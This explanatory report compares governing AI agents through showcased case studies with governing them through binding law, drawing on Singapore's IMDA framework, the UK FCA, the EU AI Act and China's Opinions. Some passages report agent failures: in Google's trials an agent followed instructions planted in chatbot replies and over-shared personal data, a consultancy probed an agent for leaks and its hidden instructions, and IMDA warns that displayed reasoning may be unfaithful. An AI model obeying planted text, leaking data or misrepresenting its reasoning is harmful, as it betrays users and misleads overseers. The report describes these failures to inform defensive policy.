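# Governing AI Agents by Showcased Example or by Binding Requirement

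## What is the difference between governing by example and governing by rule?

AI agents are AI systems that plan and carry out several steps towards a goal, using tools such as files, payments, email or other software. Regulators deal with the firms that build and use them in two broad ways. Some publish accounts of how particular firms handle the risks and leave other firms to copy what seems useful. Others write legal duties that apply to every firm of a given kind and punish breaches. Plenty of policy falls between the two, and the same regulator often does both. People who disagree over the choice mostly argue about weak firms, including whether good examples reach the firms that most need them and whether a rule written today will still make sense for software that changes every few months.

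### Agents, providers and deployers

The word "agent" has no settled definition. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) acknowledges this in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) and instead describes common features of agents. They plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set. Most current agents are built around a large language model, the kind of system that runs a chatbot. The model makes a plan, calls a tool, reads the result and chooses the next step, repeating this until it finishes the task or something stops it.

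The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together the UK's competition, financial, data protection and communications regulators. Its publication *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes agents from assistants by whether they use information to decide on an action and then take it. Looking up information, even live information, does not make a system an agent.

If a wholesaler has a hundred supplier invoices to pay each week, an assistant could tell the accounts clerk which ones are due, while an agent could match each invoice to a purchase order, work out the amount and instruct the bank. The damage the agent can do depends on two things that IMDA treats separately: its "action-space", meaning its tools and permissions, and its autonomy, meaning how much it decides for itself. An agent that can only read the ledger might misreport a balance, but one that can also move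 money might pay a fraudster, and the wholesaler may never get the money back.

The software company that sells this agent is its provider, and the wholesaler is its deployer. Under Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. A firm that builds an agent for its own use can be both. Real supply chains also include the company that trained the underlying model and the companies that supply the tools. The distinction matters because the provider decides whether the product has an approval step, while the deployer decides whether to switch it on and which employee gives approval.

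### One safeguard, two ways to govern it

Suppose the wholesaler's agent prepares each payment but cannot send it until a named employee approves it. A regulator publishes a description of who approves, what the approver sees on the screen, and what the firm logs. That is a showcased example, a regulator's published account of how a particular firm handles a risk, offered for others to copy with no duty to do so. If the law instead obliged every firm using a payment agent to obtain a person's approval before money moves, that would be a binding requirement, a legal duty whose breach can be punished or be grounds for a claim.

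The safeguard is the same in both cases, but the example reaches only firms that read regulators' publications and decide to follow it. Nobody checks whether they have done so, and nobody may have checked the original either. IMDA, for instance, invites organisations to submit their own experiences as case studies and describes no procedure for verifying them. If a firm ignores the example and its agent pays a fraudster, the example itself gives nobody grounds for a penalty or a claim.

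UK payments law already has a rule similar to the imagined one. Under regulation 100 of *The Payment Services Regulations 2017*, a payment service provider, such as a bank, must apply "strong customer authentication" when a customer starts an electronic payment, subject to some exemptions. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that this means testing at least two independent elements from among something the account holder knows, something they possess and something they are. For remote payments, the check must also tie the transaction to a specific amount and payee. Another law firm, Ashurst, reads the duty as covering payments that an AI agent starts on a payer's behalf.

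This rule differs from the imagined one in two ways. It applies to the bank, but not to the wholesaler or the company that sold the agent. It also requires a check only of who is paying, not of whether a person has looked at the invoice and thought the payment sensible, though in practice someone often has to be present to pass the check.

Payments law shows what a binding rule adds. According to the UK government's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026), it governs banks, building societies and nearly 1,200 other authorised or registered firms, whether or not they take any interest in good practice. Regulators can respond to breaches with fines, public censure and injunctions. If a bank skips a check that the law requires, regulation 77 of *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* also frees the customer from any loss on an unauthorised payment, unless the customer acted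 fraudulently. The bank then bears the loss even if no inspector discovers the omission. In ordinary cases of a lost or stolen card, by contrast, the bank may pass on up to £35 to the customer.

A duty can leave weak firms about where they were if regulators seldom inspect and customers seldom claim. Its wording may also fit agents badly. "Approval before a payment" might mean a click for every invoice, or a standing permission to pay any invoice that matches an order. The law firm Ashfords, in *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026), describes agents as pushing consent towards standing permission, made up of operational limits: maximum amounts, approved payees, an expiry date, and circumstances that call for fresh confirmation. Whoever writes a rule has to specify which form of approval satisfies it, while a case study can simply describe what one firm did.

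### The instruments in between

Most instruments have more force than an example and less than a detailed rule. The table puts them in rough order, using the invoice agent throughout.

| Instrument | Applied to an agent that makes payments | What follows if a firm does not comply or take part |
|---|---|---|
| Showcased example | The regulator describes one wholesaler's approval step | Nothing in law |
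| Guidance | The regulator recommends human approval before payments | Usually nothing directly |
| Code of practice | Firms sign up to an agreed list of steps, approval among them | Bad publicity, or loss of signatory status |
| Voluntary certification | An assessor checks the approval step against a published standard, at the firm's request | No certificate to display |
| Regulatory sandbox | Selected firms test payment agents under supervision, on agreed conditions | Removal from the scheme |
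| Safe harbour | A statute shields firms from some liability if they followed a named framework | The firm loses the shield and faces ordinary liability |
| Management-based rule | Every firm must assess the risk of wrong payments, choose its controls and keep records | A penalty for a missing or inadequate assessment |
| Detailed rule | Every firm must obtain a person's approval, tied to amount and payee | A penalty, or liability for the loss |

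The first four are soft law: guidance, codes, pledges, labels and examples that set expectations but are not enforceable in themselves. In *Soft law 2.0*, researchers on a programme at Arizona State University counted 634 such instruments for AI published up to the end of 2019. Recommendations and strategies made up 54% of them, and statements of principle 25%. Only 16 of the 634 were certification or voluntary programmes. Most AI soft law of that period therefore set expectations for firms without any arrangement for checking whether they met them.

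Soft law is quick to write, easy to amend, and can apply across borders where legislation cannot. Its main weakness is enforcement. In *Bridging soft and hard law in AI governance*, the British Institute of International and Comparative Law (BIICL) observes that compliance typically rests on reputation, public scrutiny or a firm's internal governance. A well-known brand has a reputation to protect, but a small supplier that sells only to other businesses may feel little of that pressure.

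The order in the table is only approximate, because an instrument's force depends on what the authorities attach to it. In its enforcement guide, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA, 2025) states that neither its guidance nor its "case studies showing good or bad practice" bind firms. In an earlier version, it added that such material illustrates "ways (but not the only ways)" to comply with the rules. Yet in *PERG 1.3 Status of guidance*, which deals with the boundary of regulated activity, the FCA undertakes to treat a firm that follows the guidance, in the circumstances it covers, as having complied. This protects firms that follow the guidance without penalising those that don't, much like a safe harbour, although it does not bind the courts.

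Unlike a free-standing case study, an FCA case study illustrates an existing duty, so a firm that ignores the example must still meet the duty some other way. Where no duty exists, the reader can ignore the whole subject.

Soft law can also become binding in practice for firms that want public funding. The law firm Baker McKenzie describes guidelines in Japan that work as de facto conditions for public support, an arrangement that some scholars call "semi-hard law". The Arizona State researchers make a similar point about insurance and research grants, arguing that the lack of a legal penalty matters less when a firm must comply to get something it badly wants.

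A sandbox is the hardest instrument to classify as governing by example or by rule. The EU's AI Act defines an AI regulatory sandbox as a controlled framework in which providers develop and test a system for a limited time, under a regulator's supervision and according to an agreed plan. The sandbox's conditions may bind a participant more closely than any code would, but they do not apply to firms outside it.

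Near the bottom of the table, the choice is between flexibility and ease of checking. An inspector can check fairly quickly whether a firm obtained approval for a payment, but judging whether its risk assessment was good enough takes expertise and time. Detailed rules also have drawbacks. The UK government's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* cites a review which found that the technical standards behind strong customer authentication had reduced fraud but also created burdensome friction for customers. The government has committed to start revoking the authentication regulations so that the FCA can write rules focused more on outcomes. Those rules would still be binding, but firms would have more say over how to comply, and supervisors would probably have more to judge.

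### What an example can do

Publishing the wholesaler's approval step might have three different effects, which people often run together when they say that case studies "work".

Another firm can learn from a showcased example that an approval step is feasible, roughly what it involves and where it tends to break down. This helps most when the firm was already willing to add one and lacked only the know-how.

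A published example can also signal to outsiders that a firm is good. A supplier or investor who sees the wholesaler in a regulator's publication may think better of it, even if no other firm changes anything. The two effects often occur together. The Singapore law firm Rajah & Tann, in *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies*, tells clients that the new material shows how their counterparts put the recommendations into practice "so that they can do the same". The same sentence credits the firm's own head of technology with some of the additions. This is not improper, and the prospect of credit may be what persuades busy firms to contribute. But because firms may contribute for the credit, a long list of contributors is poor evidence that anyone has learned from them.

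The third effect is accidental certification. A buyer comparing two invoice agents may take a place in an official document as proof that the regulator inspected and approved the product. Certification involves testing a system against stated requirements. The AI Act's equivalent, conformity assessment, is a process for demonstrating whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, and for some systems an outside body carries it out. A case study that the featured firm wrote about itself involves no such test. If buyers treat it as a certificate, the firm gets the commercial benefit without the scrutiny, and may use the regulator's name to sell a product the regulator never meant to endorse.

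### The floor, the average and the best

Whether any of this improves practice depends on whether one measures the best firms, the average, or the weakest. The level of practice among the weakest firms is called the floor.

In this hypothetical example, a case study raises average human oversight more than a rule does, but only the rule improves the weakest firms. Ten firms use payment agents. A person approves 90% of the agent's payments at four firms, 50% at another four, and 10% at the last two, for an average of 58%. A regulator then publishes a case study. The top four firms read it and reach 100%, the middle four reach 70%, and the last two never see it. The average rises to 70%, but the lowest rate stays at 10%. If the regulator instead introduces a loosely enforced rule that raises the last two firms to 50% and changes nothing at the others, the average rises only to 66%, but the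 lowest rate rises to 50%.

Which result is better depends on how harm occurs. The average is the better guide if harm is spread evenly across payments, but the floor matters more if fraudsters look for the firm with the poorest controls or if one bad failure can spread to other companies.

To show that the weakest firms had improved, a regulator would need information about firms it did not feature, because the featured firms were probably good already. It would have to measure every firm, or a random sample, before and after publishing the case studies, including firms that had never heard of the scheme. It would also need a comparison group that the case studies did not reach. Otherwise it might credit the case studies with a change that had another cause, such as a popular software supplier switching on approvals by default.

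Choosing what to measure is also difficult, because a firm can add an approval step and have an employee approve everything without checking. IMDA suggests tracking how often people reject or modify an agent's actions and how quickly they respond, since a low override rate may signal rubber-stamping. But a low rate may also mean that the agent rarely makes mistakes. A tester could distinguish the two by adding false invoices to the queue and counting how many the approver catches.

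Finally, the regulator would have to keep track of firms that drop out. If the two weakest companies fail or give up their agents, the floor among the remaining eight rises from 10% to 50% without any firm having improved. Customers may well be safer as a result, but the case study would not be the reason.

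## Which regulators govern AI agents by example, and what do they publish?

Singapore relies heavily on showcased examples. Its framework for AI agents illustrates advice with named companies' accounts of their own controls, and a firm that ignores both faces no penalty under the framework. Britain's FCA also publishes examples, but it supervises many of the firms that read them and can punish some of the failings it describes. China and the European Union use examples too, but rely more on legal or administrative requirements.

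### Singapore's framework

Josephine Teo, Singapore's Minister for Digital Development and Information, launched the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI at Davos on 22 January 2026. Her ministry's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026) describes the framework as guidance within a "practical and balanced approach" that sets guardrails while leaving space for innovation. IMDA wrote it for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them.

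The framework creates no legal duties. IMDA phrases much of its advice as things organisations "should consider", sets no penalty, and does not ask anyone to report whether they have followed it.

IMDA's advice has four parts, which it calls dimensions. The wholesaler with the invoice agent would first assess and bound the risk by asking whether an agent suits the job, then limiting the accounts and suppliers it can reach. Second, it would make people accountable by dividing responsibility among its own staff and its software supplier and requiring approval before irreversible payments. Third, it would add technical controls, including tests before launch, a gradual rollout and monitoring afterwards. Finally, it would tell the staff who use the agent what it can do and whom to contact when it goes wrong, and train them well enough to still pay invoices by hand.

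IMDA consistently prefers software-enforced limits to instructions in the agent's prompt. If an agent should not use a tool, the firm should block the tool, because the agent may "forget" an instruction or an attacker may persuade it to ignore one.

Version 1.5, dated 20 May 2026, draws on feedback from more than 60 companies. It adds thirteen case studies from firms and public bodies, and one that IMDA compiled about OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that launched with few security controls. IMDA is still inviting case studies and promises to acknowledge contributors.

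A company whose agent has just paid the wrong supplier has little reason to answer that invitation. Any gap between the featured firms and the rest may therefore be a selection effect that existed before the programme.

### Four cases, step by step

Dayos, a software company headquartered in Singapore, used its own agent platform to replace the system that handled its internal IT requests. Before the agent went live, Dayos scored every type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It then used the scores to sort the requests into three tiers.

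The first tier holds 60% of requests, such as password resets, access requests and status inquiries. The agent proposes a solution and the employee who asked confirms or disputes it, without an engineer taking part. Every two weeks a reviewer reads a sample of the agent's recorded reasoning. The second tier, another 30%, includes correcting links between systems and diagnosing failed connections. The agent checks logs, identifies a probable cause and writes up a proposed fix, but an engineer must sign off before anything happens. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which covers production deployments and changes to security and permissions.

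The case is useful mainly because another firm could apply the three questions to its own agents in an afternoon. Dayos reports that the switch took 45 days and saved $121,000 a year in licence fees. It does not report how many requests the agent got wrong, what the fortnightly reviews found, or what the reviewers' time cost.

Dayos also makes the doubtful assumption that every action in the first tier is reversible. A password reset is technically easy to reverse, but if the agent resets a password for an impostor, nobody can undo what the impostor reads in the meantime. The case study also leaves unclear how an "access request", which the agent handles without an engineer, differs from a "permission modification", which it is never allowed to handle.

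The day after the case appeared, Dayos (2026) issued a press release that cited it as documentary proof of how the product handles IT requests. The release also describes the product as "auditable against the new IMDA framework end-to-end". The framework has no pass mark, so it is unclear what an auditor would pass or fail. The auditability claim appears in the same sentence as two certifications Dayos does hold, for security and AI management, and a hurried buyer could easily mistake it for a third.

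The Chinese technology company Tencent describes CodeBuddy, an agent that plans, writes, tests and deploys code for its engineers. CodeBuddy may read files without asking, but it needs approval to edit them, run shell commands (typed instructions that control a computer directly) or fetch material from the network. Approval to edit files lasts only for the session, while approval to run shell commands can be permanent for a given project or command. Connecting a new external tool triggers an additional check on whether to trust it.

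Tencent has tried to make these approvals meaningful. When CodeBuddy proposes a complicated command, it explains in plain language what the command will do, including any side effects. Users can relax the defaults for low-risk projects, so that they don't get so many requests that they start approving them without reading them. CodeBuddy also checks for commands that resemble an approved one but do more. For example, if a developer has approved a command that downloads documentation and the agent later sends a similar one that also writes a file, CodeBuddy can ask again.

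The case is detailed enough for an engineer to copy, but it contains no evidence that people read what they approve. IMDA suggests tracking override rates and response times to check this, and Tencent reports neither. Tencent also does not disclose how many suspicious commands the monitoring catches or misses. This matters most for permanent approvals, because after the first click the monitoring is the main safeguard against a bad shell command running on the engineer's computer.

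GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital government services, contributed a timetable of its coding agent rollout. In October 2025 it gave its own developers two agents, Windsurf and the agent mode of GitHub Copilot, and it added Claude Code in April 2026. In the first phase it kept the agents away from critical infrastructure and blocked the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Meanwhile it built central logging, drew up a list of approved MCP connections, and ran simulated attacks on the controls. The second phase, which was just beginning in May 2026, extends the agents to developers in other agencies and later to outside contractors.

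GovTech is fairly open about its difficulties. Network settings caused problems, people had to give too many approvals, and developers found the MCP arrangements cumbersome. It responded by letting agents run some commands in a sandbox without asking, and by dropping some of the complicated set-up it had first required. Other organisations can learn from this and start with the revised approach.

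GovTech does not say how many incidents occurred or what the simulated attacks found. It also does not set out any result the first phase had to achieve before the second could start. That last omission is probably the most serious for anyone copying the approach, because a phased rollout limits harm only if bad results can stop it. The two changes made for convenience may have left security as good as before, but the case includes no measurements to show whether they did.

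**Workday** sells software for managing staff and money to more than 11,500 organisations. Its case concerns agents in its own human resources department. One helps screen job applicants and another schedules interviews. The interface tells people that they are using an AI tool with a limited range of actions. Factsheets list what each agent can do, such as summarising profiles and sending reminders, and what it cannot, such as deciding whom to hire or promote. The screening agent explains each recommendation, including the data it considered, the main factors and any uncertainty.

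Most firms could easily write a factsheet of permitted and forbidden actions. The explanations are harder to judge. Elsewhere in the framework, IMDA warns that the reasoning an AI model displays may not be a faithful account of why it acted, and Workday offers no test of whether its agent's explanations are faithful. Workday also does not report how often recruiters overrule the agent, or whether its recommendations differ between groups of applicants. IMDA advises firms to give users a human contact for complaints, which a rejected applicant would probably care about more than the notice, but none appears in the Workday case.

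### Where failures and outside checks do appear

Some of the Singapore cases describe failures more openly. Google and three government bodies tested agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. In one trial, the agent helped with applications for social assistance, and in a significant number of cases it included personal details that the application did not need. Its recorded reasoning showed that it sometimes judged the details relevant and sometimes assumed that it had to pass on everything it had. In another trial, testers planted instructions in a chatbot's replies, and the agent sometimes went to arbitrary web addresses as a result.

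These results are more useful to a weak firm than a description of good controls, because they show a particular mistake and a remedy, such as a list of permitted websites. But IMDA's summary gives no failure rates, and the details are in a separate paper.

The property company City Developments brought in an outside consultancy, Knovel Engineering, to test whether its internal agent leaked data between departments. Knovel logged in through seven accounts with different access rights and held long conversations that gradually moved towards forbidden subjects, for instance by asking about a hotel's revenue from an account limited to property data. It also gave the agent partly correct guesses about its hidden instructions to see whether it would correct them. This was an outside check, but the framework explains only the method and refers readers elsewhere for the findings. Knovel also shares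 the credit for the case.

The case of Stability Solutions, a blockchain company, fits poorly with IMDA's advice in the same document to give each agent only the minimum access its task requires. Stability runs 26 agents across almost all of its functions and gives them as much information as possible so that they can coordinate between teams. There may be a good reason for the exception, and Stability does place much tighter limits on the one agent that talks to outsiders, but IMDA publishes the case without comment. A reader who takes every case as a model would get contradictory advice about access, and a small firm without a security team would be least able to choose between the two approaches.

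### The FCA's examples and the duties behind them

The FCA has long maintained that it will not introduce AI-specific rules, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). The FCA reasons that its existing rules on customer outcomes already cover AI and leave firms freer to adapt to new technology than detailed rules would. The *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*, a UK government publication, reports that firms, unsurprisingly, strongly support this approach. But Latham & Watkins notes that firms also found it hard to work out what the existing framework required of them in new and untested situations.

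Early in 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended that the FCA publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of the year. The industry agreed less about examples than about rules. TheCityUK, which represents financial and related professional services, found that some of its members wanted illustrative, non-binding scenarios from the regulator, while others thought any further clarification should respond to clearly defined problems for which there was evidence.

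The FCA chose to use examples, a method it had already used in other areas of supervision, as the trade publication FOW (2026) reported in June. On 19 October it released *AI in financial services* (2026), whose subtitle includes the phrase "good practice and areas for improvement". The publication covers the treatment of customers, including vulnerable ones, governance and accountability, and operational resilience, which is a firm's ability to keep running through disruption. The FCA drew the material from its conversations with industry, its supervisory work and its AI Lab, which includes AI Live Testing, a scheme for trying out systems in real markets while the regulator monitors them.

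The FCA's examples differ from Singapore's collection in two useful ways. The FCA can draw on a wider range of practice, because its supervisors see firms that would never volunteer a case study. It also publishes examples of poor practice, and a weak firm may recognise itself more readily in a description of what others get wrong than in an account of a large bank's approval system.

The Consumer Duty underlies these examples. It requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm, give customers the information they need and support them in pursuing their financial objectives. The firm and its senior managers are responsible for compliance even when another company supplied the AI. LawFuel expects closer scrutiny of firms' use of AI and advises them to compare each use with the good and poor practices and keep evidence of how they meet the FCA's expectations. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA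 Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* go further and warn of supervision and enforcement over failings the regulator has detected at more than 200 companies, which would make it risky to ignore the examples.

The FCA turned to agents specifically in late November. Its *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that firms must show that they understand how much autonomy their systems have, what risks the systems create and which controls can manage those risks in real time. Firms should also consider whether to accept payment instructions from a customer's agent, and what liability would follow. The wholesaler's bank faces these questions with the invoice agent.

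The regulator also reminded firms that calling themselves technology companies does not exempt them from authorisation if their agents carry out regulated activities, and that it can act against unauthorised services. A few days later, O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*, reported the FCA's view that agents need clear limits to protect consumers. The FCA also gave further examples of good and poor practice.

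The FCA also runs two collections that look much more like showcases. Its AI Spotlight, which grew out of an event in January 2025, is an online display of firms' experiments selected by FCA staff. On 19 November 2026 the FCA (2026) launched a platform of real examples of AI adoption to help firms spot trends and opportunities.

The platform appears to be the product of the *AI in Finance Observatory*, a joint project of the FCA and CFTE, a financial technology training organisation. Firms, suppliers, consultancies and public bodies can register a use of AI that has reached at least the pilot stage. A team reviews the registration, may ask for more detail, then classifies the case and considers it for inclusion. Contributors decide whether the public sees their name, an anonymous description or nothing.

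The FCA and CFTE state that inclusion in their collection is not endorsement, certification or regulatory validation. Singapore's framework would benefit from an equally clear notice beside each case. A supplier can still truthfully tell a customer that its product appears in a collection developed by the FCA without mentioning the disclaimer.

Anonymity gives firms less reason to advertise and may persuade them to admit to problems. It also makes the example harder for outsiders to check, since a journalist or customer cannot ask an unnamed bank whether its agent works as described. Because the Observatory invites contributors to show "where AI is creating value", firms are unlikely to submit projects they abandoned as too risky, even anonymously.

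### The EU's repository and China's Opinions

The European Commission collects examples on a narrower subject in its living repository of AI literacy practices. The repository, started in February 2025, gathers accounts of how organisations train their staff to understand and use AI. It relates to Article 4 of the AI Act, which, as adopted in 2024, required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy.

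The Commission says that copying a practice from the repository does not automatically create a presumption of compliance with Article 4. EU product law gives such a presumption to manufacturers that follow certain official standards, so authorities start by assuming that their products comply. A firm that copies a large bank's training course might still fail to comply with Article 4, because its staff do different work with different systems. This caveat keeps the examples from becoming a checklist, but it also gives a cautious firm less reason to spend money on following one.

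The repository gives firms less protection than the FCA's guidance on the boundary of regulated activity, which works much like a safe harbour. The repository is also about people and covers agents only indirectly. It could help the wholesaler teach a clerk to question the agent's payments, but it would not specify which payments to block.

China's Implementation Opinions on AI agents, dated 8 May 2026, rely on the "demonstration" effect of typical scenarios to spread the use of agents, but also provide for filing with the authorities, testing and recall in sensitive sectors. A developer of an ordinary office assistant would mostly be encouraged, while one working in a sensitive sector could face checks before and after launch.

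Secondary accounts disagree about whether the Opinions are binding. Chinese ministries usually issue "opinions" as policy documents to guide officials and industry, and these rank below laws, regulations and formal ministerial rules. Under China's Administrative Penalty Law, only those higher instruments can create penalties, so a fine for skipping a filing or a test would probably have to rest on another law that already covers the sector or product. Officials can still give weight to the Opinions when they grant licences, subsidies and government contracts, and a firm in a sensitive sector would be unwise to treat a request for testing as optional.

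### The regulators' own argument

IMDA favours examples because, it argues, agents are developing too quickly for a finished text and good practice is still emerging. Regulators say that general principles such as accountability still apply, but that firms need to see how to put them into practice for software that acts. They also argue that continuous human oversight of every agent becomes impractical at scale, so someone has to work out which steps need a person, and that the firms already running agents have the most experience of this. IMDA expects organisations to adopt agents with greater confidence once the risks are under control. MDDI adds that Singapore wants to help build a global ecosystem in which AI is trusted and reliable.

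The FCA argues that existing law already sets firms' duties, but that firms lack a clear idea of what those duties mean for a new product, and that an example can clarify this without a new rule. It also sees a downside to discouraging agents, which it believes can widen access to financial tools and support competition and growth. FCA and CFTE add that firms give similar applications different names, which makes them hard to compare, and that lessons often stay inside the firm that learned them.

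Most of this is sensible, and the point about shared information is especially hard to dispute. But the argument is largely about firms that want to use agents well and need help. Building confidence in adoption can also conflict with raising minimum standards, because a careless firm may gain confidence from a showcase without copying any of its controls. The FCA can take action against such a firm if its supervisors find it. IMDA's framework contains no sanctions, so any would have to come from other Singapore law.

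| Publication | Who chooses the examples | Does anyone verify them? | Do failures appear? | What law stands behind them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDA's framework for agents | Firms volunteer and IMDA decides what to include | IMDA describes no general check, though an outside firm tested one featured agent | Seldom, with the Google trials as the main exception | The framework adds no duties, so only existing law applies |
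| FCA's good and poor practice | The FCA, from supervision, industry contacts and its AI Lab | Supervisors have seen some of the practice at first hand | Yes, as poor practice | The Consumer Duty and senior managers' responsibilities |
| FCA and CFTE's Observatory | Organisations volunteer and a team selects | The team reviews cases but does not validate them | The invitation favours successful uses | FCA rules for authorised firms, but not for every contributor |
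| European Commission's literacy repository | Organisations describe their own practices and the Commission publishes them | Inclusion is not a finding of compliance | Mainly as the organisation chooses to tell them | Article 4 of the AI Act |
| China's Implementation Opinions | The government promotes typical scenarios | Testing applies to agents in sensitive sectors | Recall can remove a faulty agent, which differs from publishing its faults | Penalties would probably need another law |

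## Which binding requirements already apply to AI agents, and how well do they fit?

Most binding rules that apply to AI agents were written before agents were common. The EU's AI Act treats agents like other AI systems, British regulators apply existing consumer, data protection and financial law to them, and some American states stop firms from blaming the software for harm it causes. The AI Act covers the widest range of uses, but its most demanding duties do not start until December 2027.

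### What the EU AI Act requires of an agent

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model are broad enough to cover them. A general-purpose model, like the large language model in most agents, can do many different tasks and run inside many products. The obligations of providers and deployers depend mainly on what the agent is for.

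Some of the Act's duties apply to almost any agent. It bans nine practices, including harmful manipulation and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities (European Commission, *AI Act*). A sales agent that pressures a confused customer into buying insurance could fall under either ban, and the Commission warns that providers may have to design safeguards against such behaviour.

The AI Act's duty on AI literacy also applies, though in a weaker form than before. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, replaced the duty to ensure sufficient literacy with a duty to take measures that support it. Firms need not guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level. Lawmakers found that the stricter version did not suit every firm and burdened smaller ones. The amendment also requires the Commission to publish practical examples of how to comply, so the law now includes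 showcased examples alongside the binding requirement.

Since 2 August 2026, providers have also had to design AI systems so that people know when they are dealing with one, unless it is obvious. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how this duty applies to agents. If the wholesaler's invoice agent emails a supplier's clerk about a missing order number, it should say that it is an AI system and that it acts for the wholesaler. Instructions it sends straight to the bank's computer need no notice. A provider that cannot predict whether its agent will contact people should make it disclose that it is an AI system wherever contact is reasonably likely.

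The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Act's text requires providers to make people aware of the AI, but the expectation that an agent should also name the person it acts for comes from the Commission's reading. The duty does not apply to a message that an employee properly reviews and sends, but it still applies if an employee merely could have reviewed the message. An approval step can therefore change what the law requires, and a regulator might have to find out whether the employee really read the messages.

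The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI for screening job applicants, scoring exams and deciding who can get a loan. These duties would probably apply to an agent that screens job applicants, like Workday's, but probably not to the invoice agent, because paying suppliers is not on the list.

The provider of a high-risk system must manage risks throughout the system's life, prepare technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It must complete a conformity assessment before sale and report serious incidents afterwards. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs. Public bodies and some private deployers must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter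 #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is consulting on a template for this assessment, which deployers will have to use before notifying the authorities of the results.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Eight of the nine bans, and the duty on AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties for AI that deals with people, and most enforcement powers |
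| 2 December 2026 | The ninth ban, on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, and the duty to mark AI-generated content for systems sold before August |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as safety components |

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses. The European Union says it postponed them because the technical standards that would show firms how to comply were late, as were the national authorities and assessment bodies that would check them. Lawmakers concluded that keeping the original date would raise costs without justification.

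The delay also exempts more systems, because the high-risk duties generally do not cover systems already on the market when the duties take effect, unless the provider significantly changes the design. Agents change often, so this exemption may not last long for most of them. Providers and regulators could disagree about whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change.

### When an agent's job changes

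A deployer can turn an ordinary agent into a high-risk one without writing any code. *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents*, from AAIF, an industry foundation for agent software, gives the example of a firm that connects a document summariser to its hiring records and asks it to rank applicants. By changing the agent's purpose, the firm legally becomes its provider and takes on all of a provider's duties.

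The July amendment then requires the original provider to hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give access for testing. These duties don't apply if the provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes draft Commission guidelines that limit how easily a provider can avoid the high-risk category. Under the draft, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A single disclaimer is not enough if the other documents show that such uses are feasible and foreseeable.

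This still disadvantages small firms. A small company that goes against a properly drafted exclusion takes on the heaviest duties in the Act but has no right to the information it would need to meet them. Unlike a large company, it may have no lawyers to notice the exclusion, and it might learn of it only when a rejected applicant complains.

### Rules for the model underneath

Since 2 August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to document their models and give information to the companies that build on them, according to *How does the EU AI Act apply to AI agents*, a guide from the IT company Sage IT. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk", must also assess and reduce dangers that could spread widely. The Commission can consider a model's autonomy and use of tools when deciding whether the model belongs in this group.

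A voluntary code of practice describes how these providers can comply. Signatories must examine four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must test a model with tools and over sequences of actions, because a model that answers single questions safely may behave differently as an agent. If they find an unacceptable risk, they must restrict or withhold the model.

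According to the preamble to the July amendment, following the code does not create a presumption of compliance, although Gardhouse and colleagues describe it as doing so. Providers can still rely on a code that the Commission has judged adequate. The code is soft law, but it gains force from the binding duties behind it, much as the FCA's examples do.

These rules were written for large-scale dangers. An agent that pays one fraudulent invoice falls far below that threshold, so the wholesaler benefits only indirectly, for example if the provider makes its model harder to trick.

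### The argument that the Act fits agents badly

The EU negotiated the AI Act between 2021 and 2024, before companies used agents widely. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act assumes a system has clear limits when it goes on sale, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that the companies involved have clearly separate roles. But an agent may gain new tools after sale, encounter situations its provider never tested, and depend on several companies at once.

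Their main illustration is an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and managed the stock, but sold metal cubes below cost and gave generous discounts to employees who asked. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, then lost more than $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters and gave away a games console. Agents have become far more capable since those trials, so the losses are weak evidence about current agents. The experiment still shows that good results in one workplace may not carry over to another, which is a problem for any law that relies on assessment before sale.

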